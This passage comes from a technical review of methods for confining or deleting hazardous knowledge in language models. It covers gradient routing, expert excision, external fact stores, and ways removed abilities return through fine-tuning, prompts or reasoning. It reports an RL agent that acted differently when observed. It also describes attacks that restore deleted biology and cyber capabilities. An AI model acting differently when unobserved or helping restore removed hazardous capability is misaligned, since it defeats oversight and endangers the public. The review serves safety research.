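The methods also differed when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module active. After deletion, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the hazardous subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. It did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

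This is the best reason to choose GRAM over filtering, since no real classifier finds everything. However, the researchers removed labels at random, so the labelled half was representative of the hazardous text. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as a laboratory method described in slang or in a language it handles badly. If no labelled example resembles that text, the module may have no features that help predict it, and the shared weights would learn it. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. They also attribute the result to absorption without having tested that explanation directly. The 0.60 was measured before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well the model resists relearning.

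### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM, LoRA and filtered models at seven sizes, increasing the amount of text in proportion. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. At larger sizes, deleting a subject put the models further behind the ordinary model of the same size, and fine-tuning recovered less of the difference. The researchers suggest that a small model trained on virology text mostly gets better at English, which it could also learn from general text, while a larger model goes on to learn virology itself, which it can't do without the virology text.

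The resistance to fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because the attack used about 0.5 million tokens from each deleted subject regardless of the model's size. The table compares this with the amount of text on each subject in the ordinary model's pretraining data, calculated from the reported totals.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens per subject | Attack as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million | 22% |
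| 800 million | 40 million | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 250 million | 0.2% |

The attack became about 100 times weaker relative to what the model had missed, so it would probably have recovered a smaller share even if relearning had become no harder. Roland and colleagues say they expected this. They also note that compute ratios compare each model with an ordinary one of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. There was only one run of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters.

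### Isolating single articles

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, which would be impractical for millions of documents. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, developed a method for that case at about the same time. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly six million articles as a separate source. Each feed-forward layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title determined which 100 sinks were active while the model read it, so two articles had an average of 1.25 sinks in common (100 × 100/8,000). The model needed no extra neurons for each new article.

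Unlike gradient routing, this method lets the shared neurons learn, and relies on interference from other text to undo what they learned. Suppose both blocks of the two-block network learn a fact from one article, but training on other text keeps pushing the shared weight a back towards zero. Each time a falls, an error appears and both weights rise to correct it. Other text doesn't lower b, the other block's weight, so b keeps its gains, and eventually b is 1 and a is 0. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which introduced the underlying design, reported a sign of this. With the sinks switched off, the loss on memorised stories began to rise late in training, as if the shared neurons had memorised some of the text and then lost it.

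Ghosal and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the average for plausible wrong answers. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar other article, the model lost facts that appeared only in the original article. It kept facts that other articles shared and facts that a model retrained without the article could still infer. NPO and gradient ascent damaged facts in related articles about as fast as they removed those in the target article.

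In a second experiment, they gave the seven Harry Potter books their own sinks in a model trained mainly on web text. With those sinks off, the model relearned the books at nearly the same rate as a model that had never read them. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten updates. Someone with the weights could turn the sinks back on, so a developer would have to set those sinks to zero before publishing the model.

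The method is designed to remove information that only one source contributed, which suits a copyright claim better than a dangerous capability. If several papers describe the same hazardous technique, deleting the sinks for one paper should leave the model's knowledge of the technique intact. To remove that knowledge, the developer would need to group the papers as one source before training, because the method cannot yet handle a deletion request that doesn't match the sources defined at the start.

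### Confining a habit

Cloud and colleagues also applied routing to a tendency. They trained an agent to walk across a grid to a diamond or a ghost, but could see which one it reached in only some runs, and the agent could tell which runs those were. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to seek nearby ones otherwise. With routing, each observed run trained either a block for diamonds or a separate block for ghosts. Using only the diamond block made the agent head for diamonds even when unobserved. This worked to some extent with only 1% of squares under observation.

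*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to language models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. It routes unwanted behaviour into an adapter on a frozen pretrained model. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors that label behaviour have systematic blind spots instead of random errors, which is closer to how a real classifier would fail. But the frozen model keeps all its knowledge, so deleting the adapter can remove only what later training added.

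### How strong the evidence of removal is

After the relevant parameters were deleted, models trained with SGTM, GRAM or Ghosal and colleagues' method relearned the targeted material about as fast as models that had never trained on it learned it. Studies of unlearning usually leave out this comparison. The result is good evidence that the deleted parameters had held most of what the network learned from that material.

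The comparison between GRAM and filtering covers only a weak attacker. The 0.5 million tokens are about 1/600 of the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, Roland and colleagues let the attack repeat its sample up to 200 times but used only one learning rate. Nobody has shown whether GRAM would still match filtering under a stronger attack. If GRAM's shared weights kept useful traces of the hazardous text, a difference between the two methods might appear only with more training.

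The evidence for removing hazardous subjects also consists of losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues say their models are too small for meaningful results on WMDP, let alone on a real laboratory task. A loss is an average over many tokens, so a model could predict virology papers much less accurately overall and still retain the few facts that matter most to an attacker.

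The studies also don't test whether the separation survives post-training, when a developer teaches the model to follow instructions. All three methods create the separation during pretraining, and post-training normally changes the shared weights. If some of the sample answers used in post-training draw on virology, the core could learn knowledge that pretraining had confined to the module.

Switching a module off also does not protect against theft, because a thief who copies all the weights gets the module as well.

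AE Studio, which carried out the GRAM research with Anthropic, reports in its *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named GRAM among promising ways to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it is not sure it ever will.

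## Detachable experts and external knowledge stores

GRAM and SGTM require a developer to decide before pretraining which subjects to separate, so someone with a finished model needs another method. Many current models consist of thousands of small networks that a developer can delete one by one, which seems to make removal easier. Other designs keep facts in a database outside the model, so a developer can delete a fact without any training.

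### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary language model, each feed-forward layer is a single network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router gives every expert a score and keeps the K highest. The layer then adds up the outputs of those K experts:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

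Here x is the token's activation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that output. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and K is 2, the first two get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The model doesn't run the other two, which saves computation. In each of its 40 layers, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts but uses only eight per token, plus one that is always on.

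The router learns whatever division of tokens among experts helps to predict the next token, while an extra loss pushes it to use all the experts about equally. Training doesn't specifically push it to use one expert for biology and another for law. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by which experts processed them in a standard model and found groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 10 points.

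Other researchers find that experts are partly divided by subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that most experts perform narrow tasks, and that some in the deeper layers retrieve knowledge of a particular field. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds neurons specific to one subject inside experts that serve several. If so, deleting a whole expert would damage the model's knowledge of other subjects and still leave knowledge of the targeted subject elsewhere in the model.

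Wang and colleagues trained a model, EMO, which routes all the tokens in a document to experts from the same limited pool. Groups of experts for subjects such as health and US politics emerged without labels, and keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered performance by only about one point. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off the biomedical experts where misuse is a concern. Their experiment shows that the experts they kept were enough for a subject, but it doesn't rule out that the other experts also contained knowledge of it. Testing removal would require deleting the biomedical experts and measuring how much biomedical knowledge remained in the rest of the model.

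### REX

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to create the missing division in a finished model. Their method, REX, came out of Shanghai AI Laboratory in October 2026. It has four steps:

1. Expand. Count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals by multiplying them by a factor such as 0.5.
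2. Relocate. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts and general text only the original ones, much like gradient masking during pretraining. The router learns from both. The new experts are off for general text, so the original ones have to manage without them.
3. Excise. Delete the new experts.
4. Clean up. Apply a light round of RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, to what remains.

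During relocation, two extra losses steer the router. Let z̄ be the average share of the router's weight that goes to the new experts. The first loss is

L_mass = λ_h max(0, τ_h − z̄) on hazardous text

L_mass = λ_s max(0, z̄ − τ_s) on general text

where λ_h and λ_s are constants. For biology in Qwen3.5, τ_h is 0.75 and τ_s is 0.02, so the loss disappears once the new experts get at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. But a new expert can still be among the chosen eight with a tiny weight, so the other loss acts on the scores themselves:

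L_rank = average of max(0, δ − (s_K − h_max))

Here h_max is the highest score of any new expert on a token of general text, and s_K is the lowest score among the original experts that the router would choose. The loss is zero when h_max is at least δ = 0.1 below s_K. If s_K is 2.00 and h_max is 1.95, the loss is 0.05.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, with biology and cybersecurity as the hazardous subjects. In the biology runs, the new experts' share of the weight on hazardous text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

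The term "relocation" overstates what happened in some of these runs. In four of the six, including both on Qwen3.5, the learning rate for the new experts was zero, so they remained slightly noisy copies of the originals. They had the knowledge only because it was copied, and removal then depended on the original experts forgetting it.

### What the cleanup says about leftover knowledge

The table follows Qwen3.5 through the biology experiment. WMDP-Bio is the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%.

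| Stage | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| After relocation, new experts attached | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| After RMU cleanup | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| New experts attached again | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| After post-training with them attached | 81.7% | 80.7% |
| New experts deleted again | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deleting the new experts left a score of 62.9%, which is about two-thirds of the measured knowledge after subtracting the score expected from guessing. The RMU cleanup produced the larger drop, from 62.9% to 32.4%, but earlier experiments reversed RMU with ten harmless examples. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some hazardous knowledge stays in the original experts and in parts of the network that relocation never changes, such as the attention layers.

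Jin and colleagues report that excision lowers the score by 48.4 points, from 80.8% to 32.4%. Both scores were measured after the cleanup, and they attribute the gap to knowledge stored in the new experts. Much of the gap may have another explanation. RMU had changed the remaining experts in only three layers, the seventh to the ninth. With the new experts attached, most hazardous text can bypass the scrambled experts in those layers, so later layers may again be able to use knowledge stored outside the new experts. Before the cleanup, the new experts made a difference of only 18.9 points, which is probably a better estimate of what they hold. Reattaching them in only the three altered layers would show how much of the gap comes from bypassing the scrambling.

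Deleting the new experts lowered Intern-S2's score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9% on average. The copying and gradient masking caused most of the drop. Without the routing losses and without switching off the new experts for general text, the score after deletion was 68.4%, only about four points higher.

### Who retrains the model

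Jin and colleagues' main result comes from fine-tuning each model further on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, with the life-science material taken out. On Qwen3.5, the WMDP-Bio score rose from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU, the best existing unlearning method on that model, but only from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX.

The researchers trained the RMU model as it was, but for REX they first reattached the hazardous experts, trained the whole model, and then removed those experts again. This is a fair test of whether a developer can post-train a model before release without undoing the removal, and REX did well. But someone who downloads the public version does not have the hazardous experts, so they cannot repeat the procedure.

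A control experiment comes closer to what an outsider could do. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the excised and cleaned model on the same data without reattaching anything. They also applied the same RMU cleanup to the original model, without excision, and fine-tuned that. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores.

| Model | Excised, before cleanup | Excised and cleaned | Excised and cleaned, then fine-tuned directly | Cleanup only, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with new experts, then excised |
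|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 71.5% | 41.3% |

In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, direct fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level before the cleanup. The harmless data seems to have undone the cleanup, leaving only the effect of the excision. The excision still helped, since the excised models finished about 16 points below those that had only the cleanup. The results were better for cybersecurity, where the excised models scored about 36% after direct fine-tuning, compared with 51–59% originally.

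Even the control is a mild test, because it uses no hazardous text and starts from the cleaned base model instead of the finished public one. The paper reports no retraining of the finished public model, though Jin and colleagues say that a released model should stay safe under fine-tuning because people routinely fine-tune open-weight models. They also have no version of Qwen3.5 that never learned the biology, so nobody can say how far the excised model is from one that never did.

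According to Jin and colleagues, the rise is smaller with the experts attached because the router sends related text to the new experts, so removing them also removes whatever the model learned from that text. The bypass around the scrambled layers may also contribute, because training is less likely to repair damage that the model can avoid. Either way, the protection depends on parts that only the developer has.

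REX also removes some legitimate knowledge. The public version of Qwen3.5 scored 72.8% on the ten biology and health subjects of MMLU, compared with 86.9% for the original. It lost only two points on the other subjects.

### Experts trained on separate data

Removal is cleaner if an expert is the only part of the model that trained on the hazardous text. *DEMix Layers* (2021) introduced an early version, with one expert for each labelled domain of the training data. Developers could mix the experts, add new ones, or remove one to restrict an unwanted domain. But the other parameters still trained on every domain, so removing an expert did not remove everything the model had learned from that domain's text.

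Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) closed that gap with *FlexOlmo*, a system for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then takes a copy and builds a mixture of two experts in every layer, both starting as copies of the public model's feed-forward network. The owner trains one expert on its own data and keeps the other expert and the attention layers frozen. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen expert, the new experts work together when they are later combined, even though they were trained separately.

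The router needs no joint training either. It scores expert i by multiplying the token's activation by a list of numbers, rᵢ, that belongs to that expert:

score of expert i = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

The list starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and the owner then trains it along with the expert. The constant bᵢ is negative, so the new expert has to beat the public one by some margin. To remove a dataset, a developer deletes its expert and its list. No remaining weight has ever trained on that data, so the removal is exact, like deleting a LoRA adapter from a filtered model. (An optional last step weakens this slightly. It tunes the router on public documents that resemble each owner's data, and a classifier trained on the private data selects them.)

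Shi and colleagues combined the public expert with seven others, including experts on news, mathematics and code, which raised the average score over 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Leaving out the news expert lowered performance on writing news and hardly affected other tasks. The public model scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model, even though it had never trained on the news collection. Deleting an expert can therefore remove a dataset's influence completely and still leave most of the ability. But in mathematics the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5, so most of that ability came from the added experts.

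Removing an expert trained on a dangerous subject might or might not remove the capability, depending on how much of the subject the public text teaches. FlexOlmo's tests did not include hazardous data. A developer who wanted to put virology in its own expert would first have to filter it out of the public text, and that filter would make the same kinds of mistakes as other data filters.

Ghosal and colleagues object that separate experts in general stop a model from learning across sources. The effect was measurable in a smaller version of FlexOlmo with four experts, which averaged 47.8, compared with 51.5 for an ordinary mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data. But the jointly trained model used twice the computation, and with equal computation it scored 46.3.

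### Facts in a database

Limited-memory language models store facts in an external database instead of in the network. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) introduced them, at first under the name "large memory" models. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on the results marked the rest of a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. The resulting database has 54.6 million entries, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio.

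The researchers also inserted a lookup into the training text wherever a fact appeared. The model learns to write the query "Napoleon, birthplace", read the value returned, and continue the sentence. It does not learn to predict the value, because the loss excludes it. Rathi and Radford masked medical words in the same way, but their model had no external store to retrieve them from.

The 382-million-parameter model got 31.9% of the claims in its biographies right with its database on and 12.8% with it off. An ordinary model trained on the same text got 14.0%. On a test of completing factual sentences, the model with its database off still scored 38.5%, and the ordinary model scored 52.0%. Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. Their marking system misses some facts, and the model can guess others from the rest of the sentence.

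A newer version, Co-LMLM, stores free-form phrases instead of three-part entries, and finds them using the model's internal activations rather than a written query. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained it on up to 90 billion tokens of web text. They tested what the weights held by preventing the model from starting a lookup. The table gives scores for their largest experiment, which used a model with 360 million parameters.

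| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Questions about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Completing factual sentences (T-REx) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Accuracy of biographies (FactScore) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Feldman and colleagues take the drop without lookups as evidence that the knowledge has moved from the weights to the store. A comparison with the ordinary model is more informative. Co-LMLM's weights hold about half as much trivia as the ordinary model's, but nearly as much about obscure subjects, probably because a model this small remembers little about them anyway. The method has not yet been shown to keep facts out of a large model that would otherwise memorise them easily.

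### What deleting an entry achieves

A developer can make a limited-memory model forget something by deleting the relevant entries from its external store. Zhao and colleagues did this for 5% of the material in TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors. A statistical test then found no significant difference between the model and one that had never trained on those authors. This doesn't prove that the two models are the same, but unlearning methods that change the weights often fail this test. Deleting the entries also left performance on everything else unchanged, whereas a model treated with NPO, the unlearning method used for comparison, lost some general ability.

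Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked the 382-million-parameter model more closely. They deleted a fact under all the names they could list for it, then asked about it with lookups working and with lookups off. Across 12,228 such pairs of tests, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time with lookups off. That figure may overstate how well the method works, because a lookup then returns "unknown", which is a strong hint not to answer. They did not fine-tune the model to see whether the facts would come back.

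More deleted answers survived when the model could still use lookups. On the original database, it gave the deleted answer 0.7% of the time. Raeesi and Roed also built small databases in which other entries pointed to the same answer, and the rate there reached 13.6%. For example, after Washington, D.C. was deleted as the capital of the United States, another entry still listed it as the seat of the country's government. The model had answered only about a third of the questions on these small databases correctly before deletion, so roughly two-fifths of its correct answers survived. Raeesi and Roed propose also deleting entries with similar meanings, which would catch more of these duplicates but remove some facts that the developer wants to keep.

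### Facts and skills

A database suits facts that can be stated briefly and looked up by name, such as the length of a virus's genome. It would not hold the ability to work out why an experiment failed, because that requires applying many general principles to a situation nobody has written down. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave general knowledge in the weights because it applies in many contexts, and they describe extending the method beyond simple facts about named things as an open problem. Emptying the database would therefore remove details that a dangerous project needs, but not the reasoning needed to use them.

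Detachable experts do not have this limit, because an expert can hold a skill as well as facts. FlexOlmo's mathematics expert alone scored 53.1 on problems where the public model scored 8.2. But it is hard to make sure that the skill is nowhere else in the model. FlexOlmo achieves this only for what the public text does not teach, and REX left much of the hazardous knowledge in the rest of the network.

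## Capabilities that are entangled, supplied from outside or worked out again

Even after a developer deletes every trace of a hazardous text from a model's weights, the model may still be able to do what the text described. The ability may depend on harmless knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. Someone can also put the missing information in the prompt, or a model that reasons well enough may work it out. These problems apply to perfect filtering and exact unlearning as much as to weaker methods.

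### Harmful abilities from harmless knowledge

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* distinguishes knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge, often across fields. A model that has unlearned one way of making a chemical might work out another from general chemistry, and one that has unlearned particular software exploits might rebuild them from basic programming.

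In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues illustrate the problem with animals. Suppose a model knows six features: ears, eyes, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, everything needed to define one is still in the model, because cats and zebras depend on it. Removing "striped" would make the tiger harder to rebuild, but the model would also lose the zebra.

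Even exact unlearning can therefore remove too much or too little. If only the forget set taught the model "striped", unlearning removes its knowledge of zebras as well as tigers, a side effect that Yoon and colleagues accept. If other text also taught "striped", the model can still reconstruct the concept of a tiger.

A developer may not have to remove every part of a harmful capability. A dangerous project may fail because one part is missing, so it can be enough to remove something that the harmful task needs and harmless tasks mostly don't. A detailed protocol for working with a particular pathogen could be such a part, since few people need it and few documents contain it. Such a part is harder to find in a general skill like looking for flaws in software.

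### How much of a skill other data teaches

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* measured how much of a skill a model learns without any examples of it. In one experiment, small models learned chess only from games without a check. The researchers then showed them the first check in games they had not seen. The models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models with ordinary training.

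They had learned to judge moves, but a related model shows what they lacked. That model was given positions with the king in check but was never trained on the replies, and it still gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check.

The paper also gives a formula for what happens when a filter misses some examples. Let f be the share of the examples that remain. For models at the same level of general progress, the odds of a correct answer are

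odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

Suppose a fully trained model has odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, and a model trained with no examples has odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. Keeping 10% of the examples gives odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 to 1, or 64%. Half of that 1.8 comes from the other data. A version of the formula accurately predicted the chess skill, and was fairly accurate for knowledge of capital cities in models with 7 billion parameters. Other skills followed the same general pattern only after the researchers fitted extra constants.

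As a model improves on its other data, the gap left by the missing examples widens, but closing it takes less data. When researchers restored the missing examples, the most advanced chess models needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new model would need, or 3–7.5% including the steps needed to restart training. To test whether the models had already learned part of the skill, the researchers taught them a version of the rule with the moves scrambled. This took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the true rule, although the two were about equally hard for a new model.

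In the test closest to a real filter, researchers removed 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. On 212 programming tasks, 18% of its attempts compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. The researchers then trained both models on unfiltered data for the equivalent of 13% of the original run. After that, 37% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, compared with 41% for the other model. A program that compiles may still be wrong, but the filtered model had clearly regained much of the skill, probably because it had already learned most of what Rust requires from other languages.

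Filtering a skill out of the training data is still better than unlearning it. The chess models that had never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned and then lost it.

### Cybersecurity skills

In cybersecurity, harmful and useful skills are often the same. For example, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs the offensive skill of writing malware with the defensive skill of writing security tools, and researching a target with monitoring threats. Removing this knowledge could also make a model less safe. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations.

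The overlap even affects the usual test. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examined 128 questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP and judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. The original model scored 58%. If it forgot everything dangerous and kept everything harmless, its expected score would be

(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%

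A method that brings the score down to 25%, the level of guessing, has therefore probably removed some ordinary computing knowledge as well.

A developer can remove a whole skill more easily than just its harmful part. *Reveal and Release* (2025) used unlearning to reduce a model's success on a set of programming problems to zero while largely preserving its mathematical ability. That model would be little use for writing any software, harmful or legitimate. GRAM's cybersecurity module is more selective, but its tests measured only how well the model predicted text. None of these experiments produced a model that could program well but could not find software flaws.

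General ability also matters in cybersecurity, since most of gpt-oss's failures on hacking tasks came from faults such as poor use of time and tools. Developers are trying to correct those faults for ordinary users, and doing so could make the model better at hacking even if it learned nothing more about security.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A language model can use information that it reads in the prompt without any change to its weights. Shumailov and colleagues call it "ununlearning" when a user restores removed knowledge this way. If M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and x a question on the removed subject, the user looks for a text c such that

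M′(c + x) ≈ M(x)

In the animal example, a description of a tiger would be enough to supply the missing knowledge. The argument applies even to a model that never learned the subject, so better unlearning cannot answer it.

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models without most hazardous biology, then tested whether supplying biology information in the prompt could make up for the gap. They had Claude write multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it.

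Circuit breaking worked much better here because it interferes with the model's ability to use information about the subject, as well as to recall it. But every defence failed against fine-tuning combined with the abstracts, even filtering and circuit breaking together.

The test shows that the models could find an answer in an abstract that contained it, which a person could also have done. Someone who already has the right document gains little from a model that repeats it. The danger is greater if the model can combine many documents, fill in what they leave out and correct the user's mistakes, but this test did not measure those abilities. Search tools make such help more likely because the model can find the documents itself.

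Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a company hosting a model must also filter its inputs and outputs, although they expect these filters to have limits too. For a downloaded model, the protection gained by removing knowledge depends on how hard that knowledge is to find elsewhere. Removing textbook knowledge from the weights achieves little if anyone can paste it into the prompt, but a rare or unpublished method is harder to supply.

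### Working it out again

People worked out much hazardous knowledge from other knowledge, so a model that keeps the other knowledge and reasons well enough might work out the hazardous knowledge again. *REDaCT* (2026) allows for this when it defines success for models that reason step by step before answering. Such a model must neither reveal the information it was meant to forget nor reconstruct it indirectly in its reasoning.

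The argument is strongest for methods and weakest for facts that come from observation. A model could derive an algorithm by reasoning, but not the year an organisation was founded. Laboratory work depends on many observed facts, such as which of several plausible conditions makes an experiment succeed. A model that lacked these facts would need to run experiments or have someone run them.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested the easier case. They used unlearning to suppress 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They then gave the models programming problems that required an algorithm as efficient as the suppressed one. Each model could run code, submit a solution and revise it after criticism from a second copy of itself. Some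 prompts also included a general hint or a step-by-step explanation in words. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms without hints. All 11 were among the 12 that a programming site rated as easier, and no model recovered any of the six rated as harder. The explanations in words restored most of the lost ability in the two reasoning models, which is further evidence that a user can supply much of a missing capability in a prompt.

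Zhao and colleagues conclude that current language models have limited ability to make such discoveries. That conclusion is too broad for a study of three small models, and far more capable ones might do much better. The successes are also hard to interpret, because unlearning may have left parts of an algorithm in the weights that the model could recall. And the problems suited rediscovery, since a model could test its program within seconds, while a biological method can't be checked so quickly.

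Filtering a model's original training data may not keep a harmful capability out if the model keeps learning after release, because it could later read about the subject or store what it works out. Even if its weights never change, an agent may keep notes and programs from earlier tasks. *OBLIVION* (2026) studies whether an agent can use these to rebuild a skill that its operator has revoked.

Roland and colleagues, who developed GRAM, respond that the same objection applies to data filtering, and that both methods are still useful. If someone gives a hosted model huge amounts of virology material so that it can derive dangerous instructions, the company can monitor that material and step in before the model answers. Deriving the subject also takes more computation than answering from memory, so removal should leave the developer no worse off.

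This is a good defence of removal as one safeguard among several. It is weaker for a downloaded model, which nobody monitors. The extra computation may also be needed only once, because whoever obtains a working answer can include it in later prompts or fine-tune the model on it. In that case, removal delays the first success more than later ones.

### Rebuilding a tool outside the model

A language model may not need a capability in its own weights if it can build another program that has it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could recreate AI tools used in biology and chemistry. The agents had 12 hours, one graphics chip, the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. They had no internet access.

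The researchers chose three tools and tested only part of what each can do. One is a closed-source program that designs molecules. The other two are ProteinMPNN, which designs an amino-acid sequence to fit a given protein shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. They scored each copy as a percentage of the original tool's result on one measure. The table gives the average of three attempts with the full paper.

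| Agent | Molecule designer | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (by copying) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

The average attempt cost $12.73 for the molecule designer, $19.22 for ProteinMPNN and $31.24 for RFdiffusion3. Withholding the full paper made only a modest difference. With just the abstract, the average score for ProteinMPNN fell from 92.2% to 84.5%.

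No agent clearly reproduced the protein-design tool RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well by returning known protein structures from a lookup table. Claude Opus 5 reached 60.0% in its best attempt, but nearly all its structures lacked an element that is common in natural proteins and present in almost all of RFdiffusion3's structures. The time limit may have been too short to reproduce the tool at all, since RFdiffusion3's own published training code scored 0% after 12 hours on the same kind of chip.

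A score above 100% means only that the agent did better on the one measure it was asked to improve, not that its copy is a better tool. Agents may also have remembered published code. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts to copy ProteinMPNN, but in only three of 24 attempts to copy the closed-source molecule designer, where the scores were just as high.

ReproBAIT is only indirect evidence about removal. Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not compare agents with and without biological knowledge, so the study can't show how much of that knowledge the work required. It does show that skill in programming and machine learning can achieve a lot when someone supplies the data. If a developer removed virology from a language model but left those skills in place, the model might still be able to help build a specialised tool.

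The agents also needed the right data to succeed, and defenders can try to control that data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues call for more work on governing access to biological data. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black reach a similar view in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, after finding that a non-biologist could cheaply retrain a biological model with a coding agent, using data the model's developers had left out. However, the improvement on unseen data was not statistically significant.

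### The same knowledge in different hands

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, objects to removing knowledge for everyone. A question about which parts of a virus antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone with a harmful purpose, and neither the model nor a filter can tell which from the question alone. Refusing fails the researcher, but answering may help an attacker who has split a harmful request into ordinary-looking questions. Developers who use unlearning decide in advance to withhold the answer from every user, including the researcher.

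Wybitul proposes that companies sort sensitive knowledge into categories and check who is asking. An identity check, costing less than $2 per user, might be enough for moderate risks, while the most sensitive biology could require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that even in the worst case, where a crude system requires verification for every question about pathogens, this would affect only 0.85% of queries.

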